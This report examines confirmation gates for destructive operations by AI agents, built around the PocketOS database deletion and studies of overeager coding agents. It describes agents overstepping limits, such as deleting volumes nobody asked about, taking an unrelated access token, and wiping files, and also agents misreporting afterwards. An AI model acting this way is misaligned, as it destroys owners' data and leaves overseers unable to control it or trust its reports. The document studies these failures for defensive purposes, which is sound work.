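# Confirmation gates and change management for destructive operations by AI agents in infrastructure

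## AI agents, infrastructure APIs and one deleted database

Confirmation gates and change management are safeguards against mistaken commands to live computer systems. A confirmation gate holds a specified operation, such as deleting a database, until someone other than the requesting agent approves it. Change management is the wider practice of recording, assessing, approving, carrying out and checking changes to a live system. Operations teams developed it for human administrators and the scripts they wrote. AI agents now do some of the same work, often without a step that requires a person's approval, and it is still unclear how much of the older practice carries over to them.

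The main hazard comes from destructive operations, which remove or overwrite data or resources that the owner may still need. A company, or an AI agent working for it, can delete a database by sending one short message to its hosting provider. In April 2026 an agent did this at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS and its provider both published accounts of the incident, which makes it an unusually good case to study.

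### How an agent gives orders to a server

An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands and calls to other software and acting on the results. The model itself only produces text. A program called a harness gives the model its task and instructions, runs the commands and calls the model writes, and may ask a person for approval before running them. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool that serves as a harness, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

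The model and the harness work in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use an outside service. The harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. If the harness asks a person for permission, it does so before running the request. In Cursor, the settings determine whether it asks. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a different data loss, staff asked the customer whether terminal commands had been on auto-run or waiting for manual approval.

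Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, publishes a sample session of this loop. A user wants an app online with a web address, and the agent creates a project, uploads the code and generates the domain, each with its own tool call. Later the user reports that a service has crashed and asks only why. The agent finds that a software package is missing, adds it to the file that lists the packages, and puts the service back online. Most users would probably welcome this unrequested repair and be annoyed if the agent stopped at the diagnosis, but the PocketOS deletion also began when an agent met an obstacle and attempted a fix nobody had requested.

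Software sends commands to a provider like Railway through an API (application programming interface). A person who wants to delete a disk can click through Railway's web dashboard, while a program sends a line of text that names the operation and its target. The request includes an access token, a string of characters that shows the sender has permission. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* compares the token to a digital key, and like a key, it works for whoever holds it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a developer relations engineer at Railway, writes, "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." (A mutation is a request that changes something.) The API treats an engineer's command, a release script and an agent the same way if they present the same token.

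The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a newer way for agents to reach the same services. It gives services a common format for listing the operations they offer to AI tools, so the maker of each agent doesn't have to build a separate connection to every provider. In Railway's version, as Abdelwahab describes it, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent then works with predefined tools and a short-lived token that is never stored in a file. The fixed list of tools limits what an agent can request, but the agent can still misuse anything on the list, so Abdelwahab's claim that it cannot "go rogue" overstates the protection. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, rather than going through MCP.

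The agent deleted a storage volume. Programs in the cloud usually run in disposable containers whose files are lost at the next restart, so data that has to last, such as the contents of a database, goes on a volume. Railway's *Using Volumes* explains that a volume appears to a running program as a directory it can read and write.

Companies commonly run at least two copies of their software: production, which customers use, and staging, which is for testing. Developers can safely break things in staging as long as nothing they do there reaches production. Railway's delete request identifies the volume only by an ID, in this case a string beginning 3d2c42fb, and contains neither the word "production" nor the word "staging". A person who saw the request on its own could not have known which system it would affect.

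### The deletion at PocketOS

Another Railway customer had already lost a database through the same API call. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that would not start on 13 April because two volumes were attached to it at the same place. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one volume through the API, but mistakenly deleted the one that held the live data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The post does not mention an agent, so this kind of loss does not seem to require one.

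PocketOS lost its database eleven days later, on Friday 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what happened in a post on X the next day. According to the post, quoted in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, the agent was "working on a routine task in our staging environment" when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details one piece of software presented were not the ones another expected. Crane wrote that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, "entirely on its own initiative".

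The agent needed a token to delete a volume and, by Crane's account, went looking for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane said PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services) with Railway's command-line tool. He said nobody at the company knew it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning of this.

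The agent then sent one request, volumeDelete, with the token and the ID of the volume that held PocketOS's production database. Crane reported that the API required no confirmation, that the whole thing took nine seconds, and that the call also deleted the volume's backups. Railway's account doesn't say how long it took. It is unclear exactly what the nine seconds cover, but a person could not realistically have noticed the command, looked up the ID and stepped in within that time, so any human check would have had to come before the call.

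The most recent backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, some rental firms could find no records for customers who had come to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Press reports, including Farrant's (2026) *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, generally put the outage at 30 hours or more. Crane's phrase, however, was a "30-hour timeline", which is roughly the time between the deletion on Friday afternoon and his post on Saturday. By then, heise online reported, PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old backup, so customers had working software for part of that time, though with a large gap in its data. The missing records were unavailable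 for longer, about two days by Computing's count.

Railway recovered the data. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, and Farrant dates it to Monday. The copy of Crane's message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is dated 27 April, and time zones may well explain the difference. Jake Cooper, Railway's founder and chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane gave the same figure, so the restore itself took up only a small part of the two days.

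### What Railway confirmed

Railway's account agrees with Crane's about how the deletion happened. Abdelwahab reproduces the request and confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, adds that the token was "account-scoped", the broadest kind the company issues. Cooper told ABC News that the request went to a legacy API endpoint that lacked the delay built into other parts of the product. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions.

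Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and why PocketOS made the token. Railway's account doesn't contradict him on these points, but Railway would have had little way to observe them because they happened on PocketOS's side.

The two accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that the call deleted them, and Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the call made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and mentions separate off-site copies that Railway keeps for disasters, but doesn't say which copy was used to restore the database. At least one recent copy clearly survived, but PocketOS could not see or restore it without Railway's help, so it was of little use to the rental firms that Saturday.

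Neither account establishes whether Cursor was set to ask a person before running commands. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software gone wrong, infers that PocketOS had switched this protection off, because Cursor by default requires approval for every action through an outside company's MCP tools. This is a plausible guess, but Crane's post does not give the setting, and the default that the site cites did not apply because the agent made the deletion with a terminal command, not an MCP tool. People have since argued about how to divide the blame between PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, and the facts above are compatible with several answers.

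### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply reads like an admission of guilt. The agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," and also listed the instructions it had broken. Crane published the reply, presenting it as the agent's on-the-record account, and most of the coverage repeated it.

The agent's explanation is better read as more generated text. A language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, which by then included the deletion, the instructions and messages from an upset user. The Daily WTF points out that the model could repeat the rules it had broken because they were in its context, the text it was given to work from, and that the right question would get it to produce a confession to almost anything. Gizmodo noticed that the dramatic lines in capital letters were apparently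 the agent's own instructions repeated back. The explanation may still be correct, and the agent may have issued the call on the assumption that it would affect only staging. But the reply would probably have looked much the same if something else had produced the call, so it doesn't establish the cause.

Such statements can be wrong, as an earlier case shows. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database belonging to a user named Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent at first told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and that Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

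The reply does include one useful detail, a rule that the agent was apparently working under, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. It covers the deletion only under the broader reading given in the reply, which was written afterwards. The session log, which records the agent's commands, is much better evidence of what the agent did. Crane later went through that log on video with Sean Regan of the software company ServiceNow, according to *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a post on ServiceNow's community forum.

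### Where the deletion could have been stopped or undone

Between the credential error and the recovery there were at least nine points at which a different arrangement might have saved the data or brought it back sooner:

1. By what test could Cursor or Railway have told this request apart from a harmless one?
2. Should an API that obeys any valid token apply a stricter rule when the sender may be an agent?
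3. Could PocketOS have kept the token out of the agent's reach, or limited it to the domain changes it was for?
4. Could Cursor or Railway have held the call until a person approved it, in a way that the agent could not complete by itself?
5. Would that person, looking at a volume ID and little else, have spotted the mistake?
6. Would a written plan and a preview of the change have revealed that the volume held production data?
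7. Would a second authorised person have caught an error that the first one let through?
8. Could a delay before the data disappeared have let PocketOS cancel the deletion without Railway's help?
9. Could PocketOS have kept a recent backup that the same token had no power to delete?

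## Which operations are destructive

An operation counts as destructive if the owner may still need what it removes or overwrites. This definition includes many deletions that nobody ever regrets, because whoever sends a delete request usually can't know what the owner will need later.

Destructive operations are distinct from risky, unauthorised and merely disruptive ones. A risky operation has a fair chance of going wrong, like releasing new code just before a holiday, but a bad release often deletes nothing and the team can put the old code back. An unauthorised operation lacks permission from anyone entitled to give it. It may destroy nothing, as when an agent reads a private salary file, and a destructive operation may be fully authorised, as when an administrator erases a customer's records at the customer's request. A merely disruptive operation interrupts a service that later comes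 back intact. One call can be destructive, risky, unauthorised and disruptive at once, as the PocketOS deletion arguably was, but the remedies differ. For example, a backup can restore deleted data but can't undo a leak.

Researchers define "destructive" differently, so their counts of destructive tools are hard to compare. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) counts a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Sending a message doesn't meet the definition given earlier in this report because it removes nothing, although it can be just as impossible to undo.

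### Who has to undo it, and by when

In classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence can restore the state before it, according to the review of earlier work in *POLAR* (2026). The PocketOS deletion was reversible by this definition, since Railway restored the data. But the definition ignores who must do the restoring, how long it takes and what it costs, which is what mattered to the rental firms on Saturday morning. It is more useful to call an operation irreversible if the people responsible cannot undo it, with the means they have, before serious harm occurs.

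Under this definition, the same operation can be reversible for one party and irreversible for another. Railway's staff could restore the database, but PocketOS's staff could not. Reversibility can also depend on how soon someone notices the mistake. Railway allows 48 hours to undo a dashboard deletion, so a customer who deletes a volume on Friday evening can recover it on Saturday but not on Monday morning. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensation for it exists "or its cost is prohibitive". PocketOS's customers could rebuild some bookings by hand, but could hardly rebuild three months of records in time for that day's pickups.

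*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses these considerations to sort agents' tool calls into five classes. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the acting party can write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. PocketOS met none of these conditions. It couldn't access a recent copy, it needed help from Railway's staff, and customers had already arrived to collect cars.

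| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can write back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
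| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or compensates for the effect | Never act alone |

Before the API call, R4 was the better classification for the PocketOS deletion, because Railway's support staff had told another customer that API deletions were permanent. In hindsight the deletion belongs in R3, because an outside company recovered the data. A safeguard can only use what people know beforehand, so it should use the R4 classification.

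Undoing a mistake can also destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi had a test program restore a whole file from a saved copy after an agent's edit, which also erased any changes someone else had made in the meantime. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the one they started from, kept the later change if it was in a separate paragraph and left the file alone if both edits touched the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the earlier state but also erased a row that somebody had since added. PocketOS had a similar problem, because the database that Railway recovered ended on Friday and would have been missing any bookings the firms had entered over the weekend.

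### Effects that no copy repairs

Restoring a copy repairs the damage only if nothing but data was lost. It cannot recall a message that someone has read, which is why Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4 even where the sender can delete the stored message. Similarly, the owner of a leaked password can replace it but can't take back whatever a stranger copied in the meantime.

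*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) illustrates the general pattern with a company that withdraws an offer after the supplier has already acted on it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the supplier's reaction, and the software can't control the supplier, so the only dependable safeguard is one applied before the offer is sent. Deletions also have effects that restoring the data can't undo, if they last long enough. Railway restored PocketOS's records from a copy, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without them.

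Trofimov and Novikov also object to placing operations on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deletion is idempotent, meaning that deleting the same thing twice has the same result as deleting it once. A program that gets no reply can therefore repeat the request without doing further harm, even if the first deletion was disastrous. But when a deletion and a write target the same place, the result depends on which comes first.

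### Hard cases

Overwriting a file erases its old contents but keeps its name. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested a set of rules that classify emptying a file as permanent deletion and block it, but only require the user's confirmation before an agent replaces the file's text. The owner can lose the same data either way. The loss is trivial if Git holds the previous version, but as bad as a deletion if the file was the only copy of a working configuration.

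Shortening a retention period should count as destructive, even though it looks like an ordinary settings change, because it leads to deletion later without anyone making a further decision. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and an agent changes the setting to one day, nothing is deleted immediately, but the next automatic clean-up removes nearly all the backups.

Deleting an encryption key leaves the data intact but unreadable. Backups encrypted with the same key become unreadable too, and only a copy of the key can restore access to them, so losing the key can be worse than losing the database.

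Stopping a service is normally disruptive rather than destructive, and Beno's rules don't count it as deletion. But if a program keeps data in memory or in its container's temporary files, a restart wipes that data. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3, which seems strict for a web server that restarts in seconds.

Deleting a parent object can also delete its children. A project may contain databases, and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by its worst effect. This is sensible, but it works only if the software can list the children before the call runs. The same applies to an infrastructure plan that replaces a database as one of many steps.

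The case closest to PocketOS is deleting "test" data that turns out to be live. The label reflects what someone once intended the data for, and a customer may have started relying on it since. The deletion removes the same data whether or not the agent believes the volume belongs to staging. It should therefore count as destructive until someone has checked the resource itself, for instance which running services use it and when one last wrote to it. Beno's rules similarly treat removing files as deletion even when a comment in the command describes them as safe.

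### How software can recognise a destructive call

The simplest method is to look for a verb such as "delete" or "drop" in the operation's name. This would have caught Railway's volumeDelete, but it misses destructive operations with bland names, and one name can cover several effects. Yao and colleagues built a program that searched the source code of MCP servers for destructive tools, using verbs, annotations, descriptions and signs of a confirmation step. When they checked it against full lists of the tools in 40 code repositories, it had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. About half of those were tools the program never found in the code, which wouldn't be a problem for a harness that already has a list of its tools. But the program flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools it did find.

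A command filter searches the text of a command instead. This matters for agents that work in a terminal, where the tool has a name like "run command" whatever the command does. A filter that blocks rm, the usual command for deleting files, misses a short Python script that deletes the same files, and it would have missed PocketOS's web request. It also raises a false alarm when a note merely quotes the command. Waghmare and Sufi warn against clearing a database query just because it begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, since such a query can also call functions that change data. They recommend clearing only narrow forms known to be harmless, rather than everything that lacks an alarming word.

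When a system relies on annotations, whoever wrote the tool decides whether it counts as destructive. In MCP, a tool can carry destructiveHint, which indicates whether its changes are destructive "as opposed to additive", and readOnlyHint, which indicates that it changes nothing. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that programs must not trust these hints unless they trust the server that supplies them. Even accurate hints are coarse, because one hint covers every possible call to a tool. Trofimov and Novikov found in a census that many tools carry no usable hint. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their five classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from their own draft label. For 20 tools, a call that needed approval under the draft label would have run without it under the hints.

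A developer who builds the harness can label the actions instead, which removes the need to trust a stranger's server. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, worked this way in 2025. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe three labels:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The system asks the user.
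- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page. The action runs.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A language model reads the proposed action and the history of the task, and decides whether to ask the user.

The model's instructions include the line "When unsure, err on the side of caution". The design uses the model's slower, less predictable judgement only for actions whose type doesn't determine whether they need approval, though for an agent in a terminal that would be nearly all of them. Caution also had a drawback, as six of the 12 users in a study thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

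Labels written by people who know the tools are still open to dispute. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two authors reviewed 148 draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed labels matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which a label on a tool cannot settle for every company.

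### How well language models classify

The remaining method is to have a language model do the whole classification. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool could do, such as read, delete, send or spend, and a tool could have several labels. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions for the model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the other 100 to test it.

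The model gave exactly the same set of labels as the people for 69.0% of the unseen tools, and the right main label for 90.0%. Across all 120 tools, it matched the people's labels exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching. Yan then simulated a user who forbids one category of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence answers to the user reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. When Yan repeated the classification ten times, the action labels changed between runs for five of ten difficult tools but for none of ten clear ones.

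Yan concludes that the classifier is "not reliable enough" to be a security boundary on its own. The test set was deliberately hard, so 14% is not an estimate for ordinary tools, and it covers all the categories of action, not only deletion. On the other hand, Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions, which could well make the results worse. (The paper's user study is a separate matter and used fixed labels.)

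Unlike Yan's classifier, Beno's experiment evaluates individual calls. It tested 22 decision models, which return probabilities for predefined questions without writing text, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Given a one-sentence definition of each of 23 hazards, the eight best models detected 85 to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12 to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each definition greatly improved the results. For one model, Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions. On a smaller set of new scenarios, it detected 95.6% of hazards.

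These are good results, but Beno was choosing a classifier for a commercial product, and other AI models had written and labelled the cases under a rulebook. The examples spelled out boundaries that the rulebook also used, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with the rulebook rather than better judgement of danger. It still seems sensible for a company that wants a model to catch deletions to write down what counts as one. However, no classifier can tell what a volume holds from its ID alone.

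### Why an unclassified call should count as destructive

All of these methods leave some calls unclassified, so the software needs a default. MCP treats a tool without annotations as destructive, and Waghmare and Sufi put unrecognised calls in R4. The argument for this default is that wrongly treating a harmless call as destructive takes only a moment of someone's attention, while the opposite mistake may destroy a database. Services also keep adding operations, so a list of known dangers is always out of date, and under the opposite default the software would treat any destructive operation missing from the list as harmless.

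Asking about every tool without a hint that marks it as safe could give people too many questions. Yao and colleagues looked at tools in 25 popular applications that their program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive. Under this policy, the share of such cases in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This is a serious problem, but a team can reduce it by classifying more harmless operations and keeping the default. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 333 have a draft label of R0, so clearing the tools that only read would remove many of the questions.

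The default also has to apply to individual commands. If a harness has an entry for its terminal tool that permits everything the terminal can do, no command ever counts as unclassified. PocketOS's agent sent its request through such a general-purpose tool.

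## Why an unconfirmed delete call is riskier when an agent makes it

Railway's API ran the PocketOS deletion without asking for confirmation, as it had done for engineers and scripts for years. The argument that agents make this more dangerous has five premises: the API assumes the caller has already decided to go ahead, the warnings are in dashboards that agents don't use, agents sometimes take destructive steps nobody asked for, they often misjudge what a call will affect, and they act too fast for anyone to step in. Some of these premises apply equally to ordinary scripts, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

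### The API assumes that the caller has decided

According to Abdelwahab, the old design exists because release scripts and CI pipelines (programs that automatically test and publish new code) rely on it. An API can't judge whether a request is wise, so the sender has to. This is reasonable for a script, because somebody wrote it, probably tried it on a test system, and may have had a colleague read it. The decision to delete may have been made weeks before the script sends the request, and a confirmation prompt would only delay the job.

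An agent composes a delete request in the middle of a task, and often nobody sees it before it reaches the API. Abdelwahab writes that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from "an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift." The API token is the same in both cases, and it shows that the account's owner gave the sender access, but not that anyone chose this particular deletion. The same is true when an engineer carelessly types a delete command, so this limit of the token doesn't by itself explain why an agent's call is riskier.

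### The warnings are in the dashboard

Railway's dashboard requires customers to confirm a project deletion and gives them time to undo it, but the call that the PocketOS agent sent had neither protection. Abdelwahab lists several other safeguards in the product's graphical interface, but concedes that agents tend to use the API and MCP instead.

Some agents, like Magentic-UI, operate a web browser and would see the dashboard's warning. But an agent that clicks "confirm" on its own request hasn't consulted anyone. The dialog makes a person pause and reconsider, and there is little reason to expect the same of an agent that has already decided to delete.

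### Agents sometimes take destructive steps nobody asked for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. It introduces OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 harmless tasks that give an agent a chance to overstep but don't require it to. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the login details for a production system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents tested also deleted the login details.

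A run counts as overeager if the agent does something the user didn't authorise, even implicitly, and the action either changes the system or reads a sensitive place such as a folder of keys. The rates therefore include snooping and altered settings as well as deletions. A fixed set of rules judges each run from the log of the agent's actions and from copies of the files before and after. The researchers made about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models, three of which they tried in every harness:

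| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, and its rates of overstepping range from 0.2 to 4.5%, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the three more permissive harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. These results are encouraging for confirmation gates, but the harnesses presumably differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The figures are also somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were fine, all of them from one type of scenario.

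How the user words the request can also matter. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one spelled out what the user had consented to. Without that statement, the overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers had picked these tasks by hand, and when they varied other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the permitted scope probably helps, but it's uncertain how much, and the user has to foresee what the agent might do. The PocketOS agent's rule against destructive Git commands, for example, didn't mention storage volumes.

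Agents appear to do less damage in ordinary use than in these tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 public code repositories and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of these episodes and gone beyond the request in 10.20%. In nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Only 11 (0.07%) left damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

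Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. That figure is rough because the model that graded the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, and the method misses any damage that nobody complained about. The developers had also chosen to make their logs public, and someone whose agent had just wiped a company database might well keep the logs private.

The low rate of damage also depends partly on people watching the agent. Among episodes with a logged resolution, 91.49% were resolved after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99%. Agents working in a terminal, where much infrastructure work happens, did worse in some respects than those in a code editor. They broke instructions in 49.49% of their episodes, compared with 32.26% for agents in editors, and when they did damage, it reached outside systems more often (7.82% against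 1.60%).

### Agents often misjudge what a call will affect

Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how much a single action can damage. Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is independent evidence. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were complaints filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. (The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that lets people undo an agent's changes.)

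They traced a cause to the model in 168 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the way users handled approvals in 105, with many reports in more than one group. The model's most common failure was an action that didn't match what the user wanted, in 130 reports:

- In 76, the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted archived.
- In 50, it understood the task but widened it. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, and deleted all of the project's code.
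- In 27, it got the command wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the terminal reads that character as shorthand for the home directory.

The harness's failures resemble the gap between Railway's dashboard and its API. For instance, a harness would block its own deletion tool, but the agent could still delete the file with a terminal command. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports involving this kind of loophole.

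Agents were also bad at noticing the harm. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users noticed immediately in 83% of the reports that cover their reaction. Even so, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved a permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

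These percentages describe what people report publicly, which is a biased sample of what agents do. A developer who restores a file with one command has little reason to file a complaint, so the 40% is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general. But companies that lose customer data have good reasons to keep quiet. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 290 reports without knowing how many sessions produced them. Tang and colleagues started from everyday sessions, so their study is the better guide to how often serious damage happens, while the 290 reports are more useful for learning how it happens.

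OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent misjudged its target. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hardware. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't find their names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of those machines may have been lost.

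People misjudge targets too. The Railway customer who lost a database eleven days before the PocketOS incident had deleted the wrong volume. None of these studies compares agents with engineers on the same deletions, so they support the claim that agents often misjudge effects, but not the claim that agents do so more often than people. An engineer at PocketOS, though, would at least have known that the company had a production database to check for.

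### Nobody has time to step in

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the story, so the developer's account is the only source for the details.

As InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) retells it, the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. In the last one, the test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleared the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The local Git repository kept its list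 of file names but lost the stored contents, so it couldn't restore the files.

The agent then announced "I broke something", which became the headline of Fadilpašić (2026). The announcement was useful as an alarm and better than carrying on unaware, but *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

The agent deleted more than 450 files a second by running a clean-up script it had written itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. A script written by a person would have been just as fast. But an engineer who has written a script that deletes thousands of files will usually reread it before running it, and may try it on a few files first. An agent can write the script and run it within seconds, before anyone has read it.

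Often nobody is at the computer when an agent acts, since being able to leave is much of an agent's appeal. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (June 2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 why a scrollbar had appeared in a web application, then leaving to do a chore. Willison came back to find the model opening browser windows, which nobody had told it to do and which Willison hadn't thought it could do. This was harmless, but an unrequested deletion would have finished before Willison returned.

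### How a small chance adds up

No study has measured how likely an agent is to delete a production database, and the chance surely differs a great deal between companies. An invented figure can still show how a small risk accumulates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 10,000 per task, and that a company gives its agents 5,000 tasks a year, or about 20 per working day. The chance of at least one such deletion is one minus the chance of getting through every task without one:

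1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 1 − 0.61 = 0.39

So the company has about a 39% chance of at least one deletion in a year, even though 9,999 tasks in 10,000 are safe. This calculation unrealistically assumes that tasks are independent and equally risky. A powerful token in a readable file makes many tasks riskier until somebody removes it, so the danger is probably concentrated in certain companies and certain months. The 39% also doesn't measure the severity of a deletion, which one company might fix in a few minutes but which might put another, without a usable backup, out of business.

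### People and scripts did this before

One objection is that none of this is new. People have long brought down large systems with a single command, and a script deleted live customer sites at the software company Atlassian in 2022. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how, on 28 February 2017, an authorised employee following an established playbook ran a command to take a few servers out of service. One input was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended, including some that two other parts of the S3 storage service needed. Both parts had to restart completely, and S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. AWS reports no loss of stored data, but a mistyped delete command could go wrong in the same way.

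AWS responded by changing the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar gaps. The limits on the removal tool would restrain an agent as well as an engineer.

Unconfirmed delete calls were dangerous before agents, which is a reason to build safeguards into the API, but agents add to the risk. A team that finds a fault in a script can fix it and run the corrected version from then on. An agent writes new commands for each task, and when it gets stuck it may use something no existing script would have touched, as the PocketOS agent did.

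### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane rejects another objection, that the API was fine and the customer mishandled the token. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Crane called the incident evidence of "systemic failures" and blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Crane criticized the missing confirmation, the overly broad token, and the storage of backups on the same volume as the data, and pointed out that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers.

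Railway accepts much of this. Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process made it easiest to create a token with too much access, but notes that a narrower token was available, that the request was valid, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

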